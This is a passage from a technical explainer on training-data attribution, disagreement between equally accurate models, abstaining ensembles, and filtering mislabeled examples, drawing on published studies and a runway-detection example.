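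This seems to contradict Schioppa and colleagues, who found that predictions became less accurate even with the randomness fixed. The results probably differ because they tested estimates made at a single point in training, while MAGIC follows the whole run. MAGIC also works only if training is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's importance roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, so engineers would have to modify them first. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting the calculation after a few hundred training steps is often sufficient, but this leaves out whatever the network learned from the data before that point.

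The test is also fairly easy. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, few of which are likely to matter for any particular test image. The predictions become less accurate as the deleted share rises towards 20%, because a straight-line estimate gets worse further from the full training set. The same problem appears in the two-step example. The 10 has an influence of 2.5 and the 1 has an influence of −2, so removing both should leave θ at 2.5, but it stays at 0. A result for one fixed run also may not hold for another seed. Averaging over many seeds would address this, but it would take many times the computation.

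For one test image, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, or three to five times as long as training the network. This would be practical for investigating a single mistake like the one with the taxiway, if the engineers kept the seed and the order of the training examples. Analysing all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than three months on the same processor.

### Different seeds, different culprits

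An explanation of one network's mistake may be of little help with the next network trained on the same data, because influence scores can be unstable. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits, then trained it again after swapping only the positions of two images of the digit 1 in the training order. The influence function's score for one of these images fell from 8.65 to 3.42.

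Panda and colleagues also repeated the training with different seeds and compared the lists of most influential examples. They measured overlap by dividing the number of examples that two lists share by the number that appear in either, so identical lists would score 1. The average overlap was 0.567 for influence functions, 0.564 for TracIn and 0.736 for TRAK, a method that uses compressed gradients. An engineer who deletes the "most harmful" examples after a single run may therefore be deleting many that would look harmless in another run.

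Averaging the scores over many seeds helps, but it hides how much an example's effect varies from seed to seed. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Both have the same average effect. Removing the first is the safer choice for someone who plans to train a single network, but someone who trains many and keeps the best would gain more from removing the second.

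Panda and colleagues treat influence as a statistical test between two sets of training runs, one with an example and one without it. The easier it is to tell from a model's output on a case which set the model came from, the greater the example's influence. They express this as a number μ. Telling the two sets apart is as hard as telling whether a value was drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ, when both have a standard deviation of 1. If μ is 0, the output doesn't help to tell them apart. Measuring μ directly would take hundreds of training runs, so their method, f-INE, estimates it from the gradients at many points in a single run.

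With f-INE the overlap between lists rose to 0.938. This makes the lists more consistent but doesn't show that they are correct, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary list would score 1. Panda and colleagues also gave 20% of the digit images wrong labels and looked for them among the most influential examples. f-INE was on average 3.83% better than influence functions at finding these images, but only about as good as TracIn, which has one of the least consistent rankings.

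### A test with known sources

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, point out that retraining large language models to check influence scores takes too much computation to be practical. They therefore built a test with answers known in advance. They trained a language model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that the model could have learned each fact only from the documents about it. They then measured how many of these documents each method ranked at the top.

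TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each fact appeared in 50. The share found by EK-FAC, which approximates the Hessian separately for each layer of the network, fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question brought TRAK's share close to zero. An ordinary search method that matches words did well throughout, but the invented names made matching easier, and runway images contain nothing comparable to search for.

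Part of this decline may come from how influence is defined. If 50 documents contain the same fact, removing one of them changes almost nothing, so its leave-one-out influence is small. But Yu and colleagues also found a flaw in the scores. With the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability given to the right answer, the gradient contains the factor 1 − p. If the network fits a training example with a probability of 0.99, this factor is 0.01, and the example ranks very low even if the network learned the answer from it.

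Using the negative logarithm of p/(1 − p) instead removes the factor. Combined with counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, this change raised the share of documents found across several methods by 35 to 72 percentage points. Yu and colleagues tested only language models, but the same flaw could well affect image classifiers trained with this loss. These classifiers usually memorise wrong labels too, so a mislabelled example that has already harmed the model may have only a small gradient.

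### Datamodels and data support

Ilyas, Park and colleagues trained hundreds of thousands of networks and used the results to work out which training examples matter. Their method, called datamodels, predicts the effects of whole groups of examples, while Feldman and Zhang used random subsets to measure the effects of single examples.

Ilyas and colleagues first drew 300,000 random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a network on each, which takes about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors. For every test image, they recorded each network's margin, which is the score of the correct category minus the highest score of any other category. A positive margin means the network classified the image correctly, and the margin's size shows how close the network came to changing its answer.

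They then fitted a formula, called a datamodel, to the margins for each test image:

predicted margin = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀₀₀₀x₅₀₀₀₀

Here xᵢ is 1 if training image i was in the random half and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, and wᵢ is the amount that image i adds to the margin. The fitting procedure penalises large values of wᵢ, which sets many of them to zero, on the assumption that a prediction doesn't depend on every training image. The same 300,000 networks are used for every test image.

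This simple formula is surprisingly accurate, given that neural network training is far from linear. When Ilyas and colleagues drew new random halves and trained 100 networks on each, the correlation between the predicted and average margins was above 0.99. They also removed sets of 10 to 1,280 images, many of them chosen for their likely effect on a particular test image, and the predicted effects had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual ones. This test is more demanding than MAGIC's random deletions, although it concerns the average over many training runs instead of a single run.

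Ilyas and colleagues used the datamodels to look for the data support of a test image, which is the smallest set of training images whose removal makes networks misclassify the test image on average. There are too many possible sets to try them all, but if the formula is right, the most damaging set of k images to remove is the k images with the largest values of w. They removed the top 10, 20, 40 and so on, and retrained several networks each time. From the results, they estimated how many images they had to remove for the average margin to reach zero, and added 20% as a precaution.

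They did this for 300 random test images. The estimated support was 250 images or fewer for about half of them, and under 40 for a fifth. Ilyas and colleagues describe 250 images as 0.4% of the training set, but it is 0.5% of the set's 50,000 images. Their introduction gives fewer than 200 images for the same half, which would be 0.4%, but the difference hardly affects the conclusion.

For over 90% of the 300 images, retraining confirmed that removing the estimated set causes misclassification. The true support may be smaller, because a better search could find a smaller set. To flip the predictions on a fifth of the test images, datamodels needed 40 removals per image, while the best of the other methods tested needed more than 600. A large estimate may therefore only reflect a poor search.

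Wrong labels do more damage than missing examples. Ilyas and colleagues found that for half of the test images, mislabelling 35 training images chosen for that test image, or 0.07% of the training set, was enough to flip the prediction. Feldman and Zhang found that a single training image had a large effect on fewer than one test image in ten. It seems that most predictions don't depend on any one example, but many depend on a fairly small group.

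### Flipping sets in text classification

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for similar sets without training thousands of models. They used logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores for the features of a text. Its loss is convex, so the influence function should work well. For each prediction, they estimated how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability. They added examples to a set, starting with the most influential, until the total estimated change was enough to flip the answer. They then re-estimated the influences with the set removed and looked for a smaller set inside it. To check the result, they retrained the model and saw whether the answer flipped.

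A follow-up study, *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023), changed the labels of the chosen examples instead of removing them. The table gives results on the four kinds of text that both studies used, for models that represent a text by the words it contains. All figures are percentages of the test texts.

| Texts | Set found for removal | Flipped after removal and retraining | Set found for relabelling | Flipped after relabelling and retraining |
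|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 100% | 72% |
| Student essays | 12% | 11% | 77% | 40% |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 99% | 87% |
| Tweets | 99% | 91% | 100% | 75% |

Removing training examples could flip nearly four in five predictions about movie reviews but only about one in nine about essays. The essays are more complex, and the model only had to separate the top 10% of grades from the rest, so many of its predictions may have rested on the large majority of ordinary essays. The sets the search found were similar in size, averaging 151 reviews and 134 essays. Because the search relies on estimates, it can miss a set that would flip the prediction.

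Across the relabelling study's datasets and models, only 39% to 87% of the predictions flipped after retraining, despite the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can "always" flip a prediction. The straight-line estimate is probably less accurate for relabelling than for removal, because relabelling changes the training set more.

Both studies found confident predictions that a small set of training examples could reverse. In the removal study, a model wrongly classified a positive movie review as negative, and removing one training example corrected it. That example was a negative review of another film, and the two reviews had little in common except that both mentioned sex and drugs. An engineer who accepts every prediction with a high confidence score would therefore accept some that depend on very few training examples. The size of the flipping set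 helps identify them.

Average accuracy can miss this kind of fragility too. In the relabelling study, Yang and colleagues deliberately mislabelled between 0 and 30% of the training examples. As that share rose, accuracy on the test set hardly changed, but the number of further labels they had to change to flip a prediction clearly fell.

### What a small flipping set proves

If retraining confirms a flipping set, a model trained without those examples would usually give a different answer on this case. The examples may be mislabelled, or they may be correct but rare. Yang and colleagues note that several different sets may each be able to flip the same prediction, so this set may not be the only explanation.

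A flipping set is also a worst case. The search tries to find the most damaging set of images to remove, and a random loss of data would almost never remove that set. Suppose a CIFAR-10 test image has a support of 250 images, and a disk fault destroys 250 of the 50,000 training images at random. On average, only 1.25 of the lost images would belong to the support, so the prediction would almost certainly stay the same. Removing 250 well-chosen images can flip the prediction for about half of the test images, but losing 250 random images would change far fewer predictions.

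Real errors in training data are often not random, though. A wrong runway coordinate in LARD, for example, would spoil every synthetic image of that runway, and an annotator who misunderstands an instruction will probably repeat the mistake on similar images. Ilyas and colleagues found that the training images with the largest effects on a prediction usually look like the test image, and are sometimes near-copies of it. An error that affects a whole group of similar images could therefore affect much of a prediction's support at once. Someone who poisons the training data could target the most damaging examples, so the worst case is relevant to security as well as to accidents.

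For accidental errors, testing groups of examples that could plausibly go wrong together would be more informative than searching for a flipping set. It would show how the detector's answers change after mistakes that people are likely to make, while the search shows only how few examples could change them. An engineer could remove or relabel all the images from one runway, annotator or camera, and retrain a few times with different seeds. With the 22 runways that Dario and colleagues used for training and five seeds each, this would take 110 training runs for removal and another 110 for relabelling, which is a lot of computation but feasible.

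## Different answers from equally accurate models

Equally accurate models can give different answers on the same case, which is called predictive multiplicity. This often happens with networks trained from different random seeds. Only one network goes into the aircraft, and the test results may not justify choosing it over the others.

Equally accurate models can disagree about many inputs. Two networks that each misclassify 40 of 1,000 boxes are both 96% accurate, but they could disagree about no boxes, if they make the same 40 mistakes, or as many as 80, if they misclassify entirely different boxes.

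### Where the differences come from

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject and traces the differences to choices that developers make. Some choices are deliberate, such as using a simpler model because people can understand how it reaches its answers. Others follow convention, such as using a popular network design that nobody has compared with the alternatives. The choice of random seed is arbitrary, because developers can't tell what effect it will have until training is over. Researchers call the models that meet the developer's performance requirement the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Measures of uncertainty usually also include models outside this set, which nobody would deploy.

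Two training runs can differ in the random seed, a modelling choice such as the number of layers, the sample of examples collected, or the labels given to the same examples. To find out whether an answer depends on one of these, an experiment can change it and hold the rest fixed.

### Fifty networks from one training set

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images to measure the effect of the random seed. The images were blood cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and OCT scans of the retina. For each kind of image, they took four network designs pretrained on ImageNet and trained each whole network 50 times, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. This produced 1,000 networks. They used the other 500 to compare a small and a large version of one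 design.

They first checked whether the networks in each group of 50 differed in accuracy by more than chance. They calculated each network's 95% confidence interval, the range of true error rates that fit its results, and counted two networks as different only if their intervals didn't overlap. By this standard, only two of the 1,000 networks differed from the best in their group. A network's validation score was also a poor predictor of its test score.

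The standard is weak, especially for the ultrasound test set, which has only 156 images. The best ResNet50 network misclassified 9.6% of them, and another would have had to misclassify 21.8% before the intervals separated. Lockfisch and colleagues also used McNemar's test, which uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. This test separated many more networks. For abdominal CT scans and the ConvNeXt design, only 12.2% of the other networks were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. The best of the 50 was probably partly lucky on those images, and 67.3% were indistinguishable from the first network trained. Every group still contained networks that McNemar's test could not separate from the best, but the finding that nearly all were equally accurate depends on the weaker test.

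To measure the stability of the answer on a single image, Lockfisch and colleagues calculated the chance that two networks picked at random from the group agree. Suppose ten networks split 7 to 3. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick a first and a second network. Both come from the seven in 7 × 6 = 42 of them and from the three in 3 × 2 = 6, so the agreement is

(7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 0.53

With two categories, even a 5 to 5 split scores 0.44, so they rescaled the measure to run from 0 for the most even split possible to 1 for unanimity. The 7 to 3 split then scores 0.16.

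An image counts as unstable if the 50 networks don't all give it the same label. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for blood cells with ConvNeXt to 50% for breast ultrasound with EfficientNetB2. The ultrasound figure comes from 156 test images, so sampling error alone could put it off by about 8 percentage points. The ultrasound networks were also trained on only 546 images, compared with about 12,000 for blood cells.

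The 50% is measured across the whole group of networks, and an image counts as unstable if even one network disagrees with the rest. Two EfficientNetB2 networks picked at random agreed on 89.4% of the ultrasound images, so if two hospitals each installed one, about one patient in ten would get a different answer at the second hospital. Networks trained from scratch might well disagree more, because these 50 shared their pretrained weights.

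### Changing the data instead of the seed

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured the effects of the seed and the data on seven datasets, most of them about credit or medicine. They trained hundreds of networks with different seeds, and hundreds more that differed only in which one training example was left out. They then drew small random groups of these networks and counted the test cases on which any two in a group disagreed.

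Changing the random seed caused more disagreement than removing one training example on six of the seven datasets. On German Credit, which has only 800 examples, networks with different seeds disagreed on 57% of the test cases, compared with 26% for networks that each lacked one example. On the other six datasets, disagreement ranged from 3.7% to 9.8% for different seeds and from 3.1% to 6.3% for missing examples. The exception was a dataset of colorectal tissue images, where disagreement was 3.7% for different seeds and 4.2% for missing examples.

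A large effect from removing one example doesn't necessarily mean that the example was important. Schioppa and colleagues found that a small change early in training can grow exponentially, so removing even an irrelevant example may affect the model much as changing the random seed would.

Training each model on a fresh set of examples can reveal disagreement that varying only the models' seeds and settings misses. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues tested this in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) with decision trees, which classify a case through a series of simple questions about it. In an artificial dataset, half of the cases came from a region where the two categories overlap completely, so equally good trees should be evenly divided on how to classify them. But 10,000 trees trained on the same 8,000 examples gave similar answers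 in that region, even though their seeds, depths and splitting rules varied. When each tree was trained on a fresh set of examples, the trees divided as expected.

Fresh data is rarely available, so Frohnapfel and colleagues also tried bootstrapping. This method builds a new training set by drawing examples at random from the existing one and putting each back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. Just 200 trees trained on such samples came close to the right result. On real employment data, comparing trees that shared one training set again revealed the fewest people with conflicting predictions. The standard for equal accuracy was loose, since a tree could be up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best one.

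For the neural networks that Black and colleagues tested, changing the seed usually mattered more than removing one training example, but they did not redraw the whole training set. Frohnapfel and colleagues redrew theirs and found disagreement that varying the seed and design of the trees had missed. These results don't show that either the seed or the data always matters more, but an engineer who varies only the seed may conclude that an answer is stable when it depends on which examples someone happened to collect.

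Labels can also vary by chance. Whether a borrower misses a payment may depend on an illness or a lost job, so a training set of loans records only one of many possible outcomes. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) study how a model's predictions would change if the labels had come out differently in *Observational Multiplicity*. They train a model, use its predicted probabilities to draw a new label for every example, and retrain on the new labels. They repeat this many times and call the variance of each case's predicted probability across the retrained models its regret. They don't require the retrained models to be equally accurate, because they all come from the same procedure.

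For logistic regression, regret is approximately p(1 − p)/n in a group of n people who share the same features and probability p, if their features are unrelated to everyone else's. If p is 0.5 and n is 25, the regret is 0.01, so the prediction typically moves by about 10 percentage points (the square root of 0.01). With 2,500 people, it moves by about 1 point. Predictions move the most for cases with few similar examples, as with Feldman's singletons.

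George and colleagues applied the method to a decision-tree model that predicts late payments on about 13 million American home loans. For 98% of the loans, the regret was below 0.0001, which means the prediction typically moves by less than 1 percentage point. The highest regret was 0.022, which corresponds to a move of about 15 points. Loans with a recorded late payment were more likely to have high regret.

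The method relies on the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident network could seem more stable than it is. In the extreme case, a model that is certain of every answer always draws the same labels, so its estimated regret is zero even if it is wrong. In tests with known probabilities, the method also usually underestimated the regret of the most fragile cases in telemarketing data.

Developers also change the data when they prepare it. *Data as a Lever* (Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi, 2026) studies neighbouring datasets, which are the same size and differ in only a few examples. Filling in the missing values of one dataset in two different ways produces such a pair. On income data, the share of people with conflicting predictions ranged from 14% to 24%, depending on the method used.

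In the same study, datasets whose categories overlapped more tended to produce less disagreement, although earlier research had found more disagreement on noisier tasks. The results differ because the studies defined a good model differently. Suppose a good model may make at most 100 training errors. If a developer replaces an easy example with one that every good model gets wrong, any model that already had 100 errors now has 101 and no longer qualifies. The models that still qualify are a subset of the earlier ones, so they can't disagree on more cases. Earlier studies instead compared different tasks and adjusted the limit to each one. A low rate of disagreement may therefore mean only that few models qualified.

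### Whether better models disagree less

Lockfisch and colleagues argue that larger networks reduce multiplicity when they are also more accurate. They compared two versions of EfficientNet, with 5.3 million and 19.5 million weights. On OCT scans, the larger version raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1% and the share of stable images by 9.9 percentage points. On ultrasound images, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1% and the stable share by 12.8 points. Neither measure changed much on the other three kinds of image.

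Lockfisch and colleagues attribute the opposing argument to Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who say that a more complex model can fit the same data in more ways, so multiplicity may grow if extra accuracy comes from extra complexity. The two findings are compatible because the experiments behind this view compared simple linear models with deep networks, while both versions of EfficientNet already had far more weights than training images.

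Accuracy limits disagreement, because two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Within that limit, agreement also depends on whether the models make the same mistakes, so the more accurate design isn't always the more consistent one. On ultrasound images, EfficientNetB2 had the highest average accuracy of the four designs, 88.5%, but the lowest agreement between pairs of networks, 89.4%. GC ViT had an average accuracy of 84.6%, but its networks agreed on 91.2% of the images. The gap in agreement is only about three images out of 156.

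An overall improvement can also make some answers less stable. The ultrasound figures for the two EfficientNet versions imply that 34 images became stable with the larger network and 14 became unstable. An engineer who replaces a detector with a more accurate one should therefore check which cases got worse.

### Whether arbitrariness is wrong in itself

Some researchers object to multiplicity because a decision about a person shouldn't depend on a random number. *Systemizing Multiplicity* repeats a comparison to a judge who decides cases by coin toss. Ganesh and colleagues think arbitrariness is most serious in fields like law and medicine, where a person often faces a single decision with no equivalent alternative. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if equally good models give different answers about a person, none of them can make a meaningful decision about that person. They think this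 conflicts with the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report accuracy for specific persons. They acknowledge that the Act doesn't specify how to choose those persons.

Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't wrong unless some other right requires a reason for it. Lockfisch and colleagues reply that patients do have such rights, including informed consent and consistent treatment. Variety among models can also protect people. A job applicant rejected by one employer's model can apply elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same model, the applicant may be rejected everywhere. *Data as a Lever* describes a compromise by Gur-Arieh and Lee, who prefer consistency for factual questions or a single decision-maker, and diversity for questions of values or many decision-makers.

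Whether an image shows a runway is a factual question, so this rule favours consistency. But if an airline installs the same network in every aircraft, a mistake about one runway affects all its flights there. For safety, being right matters more than avoiding arbitrariness, and disagreement between models is useful because it proves that at least one of them is wrong.

### Answering only when the models agree

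An ensemble can abstain when its members disagree. Lockfisch and colleagues formed ensembles of two, five and ten networks that answer only when every member agrees. Suppose 70% of the networks a training procedure could produce would call a certain box a runway. Two networks from this procedure agree about the box 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but ten agree less than 3% of the time, so a large ensemble nearly always abstains. Even if 90% would call it a runway, ten agree only 35% of the time, so if the box is a runway, the ensemble usually withholds a correct answer.

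The table gives results from Lockfisch and colleagues for ResNet50.

| Images | Test images | Error rate of the best network | Agreement between two networks | Agreement between two ensembles of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 5.2% | 95.9% | 97.5% |
| OCT | 1,000 | 9.1% | 94.6% | 96.2% |
| Chest X-ray | 500 | 16.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |
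| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 9.6% | 90.0% | 87.9% |

The last column covers only the cases that the first ensemble answered, and it seems to count an abstention by the second ensemble as a disagreement. This may explain the lower figure for ultrasound, where the networks disagree on many images. The ensembles were also more accurate than single networks on the cases they answered.

Black and colleagues use a less strict rule. Suppose the two leading answers were equally common among all the networks that the training procedure could produce. Their ensemble answers if a vote at least as lopsided as the observed one would then have a probability of at most 5%. With five networks, even a unanimous vote has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%, so the ensemble always abstains. Ten networks can answer on a 9 to 1 vote, and twenty on a 15 to 5 vote. Adding members therefore tends to raise coverage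 under this rule, while it can only lower coverage under a rule that requires unanimity.

Ensembles of ten networks trained from different seeds abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases in six datasets and on 29.1% of cases in German Credit. On German Credit, abstaining reduced wrong answers from 25.4% of all cases under an ordinary vote to 13.3%, but it also reduced correct answers from 74.6% to 57.6%. Abstaining removed more correct answers than wrong ones on six of the seven datasets. This is expected when ensembles abstain on cases that divide the networks fairly evenly, because the majority is still right on many of them.

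In return, whenever two ensembles both answered a case, they gave the same answer. Black and colleagues also prove that an ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving an answer other than the procedure's most common one. But if the most common answer is wrong, the ensemble reliably repeats the mistake.

With the chest X-rays, even the best ResNet50 got 16.8% of the answers wrong, while two of these networks disagreed on only 3.3%. Most of their mistakes must therefore have been the same, and an ensemble can't detect mistakes that all its members share. Lockfisch and colleagues attribute them to biases common to all the networks. The training labels may be one source of these biases. Some were marked "uncertain", and the researchers converted these to "present" for three conditions and "absent" for the rest. Every network learned from the same converted labels, including any errors the conversion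 introduced.

Training each member on a different bootstrap sample might reveal some errors of this kind. A sample as large as the training set leaves out any given example about 37% of the time, so if an answer depends on one wrong label, about that share of the members would not have been trained on it and might give a different answer. Members might also disagree when an answer depends on a correct label for the only example of a rare kind, so the ensemble would also abstain on rare cases that it could have classified correctly. Lockfisch and colleagues advise against bootstrapping for deep networks because of the computation it requires and because medical data on some conditions is already scarce.

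Bootstrapping also can't remove an error that many examples share. If a runway coordinate in LARD were wrong, every bootstrap sample would include hundreds of the affected images. The models trained on those samples would probably all learn the same mistake, so someone would have to find the error in the data.

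## Checks before deployment: cleaning the training data and testing on held-out data

Engineers can check the training data for errors, such as a wrong runway coordinate, before they train the final model, and they can test the finished model on examples it has not seen. Both checks rely on labels, so the same mistake in all the labels can go undetected.

### Filtering the training set with classifiers

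Few teams can afford to check every label by hand, so they use classifiers to pick out the suspicious ones. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, proposed a filter that works as follows:

1. Divide the training set into four parts.
2. Train three different kinds of classifier on three of the parts, and use each to classify the examples in the fourth.
3. Repeat this for the other parts, so that every example has three answers from classifiers that did not learn from it. This is called cross-validation.
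4. Compare the answers with the label. A majority filter drops the example if at least two of the three disagree with its label. A consensus filter drops it only if all three do.
5. Train the final classifier on the examples that remain.

A filter can drop a correct example or keep a wrong label. Let p be the chance that one classifier disagrees with a correct label, and q the chance that it agrees with a wrong one. If the three classifiers make their mistakes independently, the chances for the whole filter are:

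| Rule | Drops a correct example | Keeps a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3p²(1 − p) + p³ | 3q²(1 − q) + q³ |
| Consensus | p³ | 1 − (1 − q)³ |

If p and q are both 0.2, the majority filter drops 10.4% of the correct examples and keeps 10.4% of the wrong labels. The consensus filter drops only 0.8% of the correct examples but keeps 48.8% of the wrong labels.

Brodley and Friedl tested both rules on five datasets. In one, the task is to classify 3,398 places on Earth into 11 kinds of land cover from monthly satellite measurements of vegetation. They randomly changed some training labels between kinds of land cover that an expert considered easy to confuse, but did not change the test labels. The table gives their results, in percentages, for a final classifier that uses the nearest-neighbour rule.

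| Training labels changed | Accuracy without a filter | Accuracy with majority filter | Accuracy with consensus filter | Correct examples dropped (majority / consensus) | Wrong labels kept (majority / consensus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.3 | 87.2 | 87.5 | – | – |
| 3.5 | 84.2 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 16 / 6 | 5 / 14 |
| 6.8 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 17 / 6 | 9 / 25 |
| 14.2 | 76.5 | 85.0 | 82.8 | 20 / 7 | 18 / 42 |
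| 21.7 | 71.9 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 26 / 8 | 28 / 55 |
| 29.4 | 67.3 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 29 / 10 | 37 / 66 |

When Brodley and Friedl changed 14.2% of the labels, the majority filter recovered most of the lost accuracy. When they changed 3.5%, it dropped an average of 569 examples, but they had changed the labels of only 101 of these. Some of the other 468 may already have been mislabeled, since the three maps that supplied the labels agree on only about 20% of the Earth's land. Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data is plentiful and the consensus filter when it is scarce.

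The classifiers' mistakes were not independent. With 14.2% of the labels changed, the consensus filter dropped 7% of the correct examples. If the mistakes had been independent, each of the three classifiers would have had to disagree with about 41% of the correct labels to produce that figure, but the nearest-neighbour rule disagreed with only 24%. A unanimous vote against a label is therefore weaker evidence that the label is wrong than the formula implies.

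### Results without added noise

Experiments that add wrong labels to the data favour filtering, because the filter is certain to have errors to find. Smith and Martinez (2013), in *An Extensive Evaluation of Filtering Misclassified Instances in Supervised Classification Tasks*, tested nine learning methods on 54 datasets without adding noise. When each method filtered its own training data, accuracy did not improve significantly for any method and fell significantly for four. For naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, average accuracy fell from 76.9% to 75.9%.

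Filtering with all nine methods together worked better and raised the accuracy of every method. A neural network, for instance, improved from 81.7% to 83.4%. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Smith and Martinez tried dropping examples that 50%, 70% or 90% of the methods misclassified, and for each dataset they reported whichever threshold gave the highest accuracy in the same cross-validation.

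A simple vote among the nine methods, trained on unfiltered data, did better still, at 84.4%. Filtering the data first lowered the vote's accuracy to 83.6%, even with the best share for each dataset. Smith and Martinez suggest that the methods become more alike when they learn from filtered data, which makes a vote less useful. Brodley and Friedl found the opposite on the land-cover data with 14.2% of the labels changed. There, a vote without filtering reached 80.1%, while the nearest-neighbour rule reached 85.0% after majority filtering. Filtering seems to help most when many labels are wrong, but an engineer usually doesn't know in advance how many are. Smith and Martinez looked for properties of a dataset that would predict whether filtering helps, but found no satisfactory rule.

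### Confident learning

A voting filter uses only the categories its classifiers predict. Confident learning, a more recent method, also uses the predicted probabilities. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains that the method obtains these probabilities by cross-validation and uses them to estimate how often examples of each true category carry each label.

The method first calculates a threshold for each category, which is the average probability that the model gives to the category over all examples with that label. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 for "runway" and 0.7 for "not runway". If the model gives an image labelled "runway" a probability of 0.75 for "not runway", the label counts as a probable error because 0.75 exceeds 0.7. An image labelled "not runway" to which the model gives a probability of 0.75 for "runway" doesn't count, because the model gives a higher probability, 0.9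 on average, to images labelled "runway".

Counting these cases for each pair of categories gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong. The method then marks about that many examples. It can choose those whose own label has the lowest probability, those where another category's probability exceeds the label's by the most, or only those that meet both criteria.

Confident learning works well on some datasets. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested it on versions of CIFAR-10 with wrong labels, some from human annotators and some made at random. The method estimated error rates at between 70% and 101% of the true rate, and 92% to 97% of the examples it marked were mislabelled. On CIFAR-100 with labels from human annotators, it estimated that 34.7% of the labels were wrong, when the true figure was 41.3%.

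Confident learning did much worse on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test document classifiers. The pages come from lawsuits against tobacco companies and fall into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed every page and found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. In the test set, 11.8% were wrong or doubtful. When they applied confident learning to the test set with eleven models, it estimated that 2.0% to 6.0% of the labels were wrong and found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the bad ones. Of the pages it marked, 40% to 57% had bad labels.

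The likely reason is that the errors in RVL-CDIP follow a pattern. Of the "letters" that Larson and Leach moved to another category, 84% were memos. A model trained on these labels learns to classify such memos as letters, so its confident prediction matches the wrong label. LayoutLMv3, the most accurate of the eleven models, found the fewest bad labels. On the test pages whose category Larson and Leach corrected, it repeated the original wrong label 75.8% of the time. The errors in the CIFAR datasets are probably more scattered, so they are easier to find because models have more trouble learning them.

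Other ways of finding wrong labels don't need cross-validation. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many of them and found that none was best in every case. The most reliable method averages a network's probabilities over a single training run, then measures how far the probability of the likeliest other category exceeds that of the labelled one. It works because networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise wrong labels. In the comparison, each method marked as many examples as there were wrong labels. Engineers rarely know that number, and on RVL-CDIP an engineer who relied on confident learning's estimate of it would have checked far too few examples.

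For data like LARD, cross-validation can miss labeling errors if engineers divide the images at random. If one runway's coordinates are wrong, a random division spreads its images across all the parts, so each classifier learns from some of the mislabeled images and may agree with the wrong labels on the rest. If the engineers keep all images of a runway in the same part, the classifiers that check those images have not learned from the error and should place the corners where the runway actually appears. They may also disagree with the correct labels of an unusual runway, so someone has to look at the images.

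### Rare examples that look like errors

All these methods flag an example when its label does not fit what a model has learned from other examples. A correct label on a rare example may not fit either. Feldman's singletons, the only training examples of their kind, are an extreme case. On the line of A and B examples, a classifier trained without the lone A at 14 labels it B. A majority or consensus filter would probably drop it, whether it is a mistake or the first example of a rare kind. A consensus filter would keep it only if at least one of its classifiers happened to label it A.

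Brodley and Friedl saw a severe version of this problem in data on bush fires in Victoria, Australia. The classifier had to predict from the weather whether a day would have no fire or a fire of one of seven grades of severity. The training set had 2,481 days without a fire and 972 with one. Before Brodley and Friedl changed any labels, the majority filter dropped 95% of the fire days, leaving about 49. It kept almost none of the 16 days with the two most severe grades of fire. The consensus filter also flagged nearly all the fire days.

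Filtering nevertheless raised the measured accuracy of a decision tree. About 70% of the days had no fire, and after filtering the tree was biased towards predicting no fire every time. The filter had removed almost all the examples from which the tree could have learned to predict a fire. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the weather measurements could not separate the grades of fire, or that people had graded the fires too subjectively.

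Counting the examples in each category before and after filtering would have revealed this loss. Such a loss is harder to notice when the rare examples have no category of their own. LARD labels a runway half in the shadow of a mountain like any other runway, so a count by category would not show that a filter had dropped every such image.

### What to do with a suspicious example

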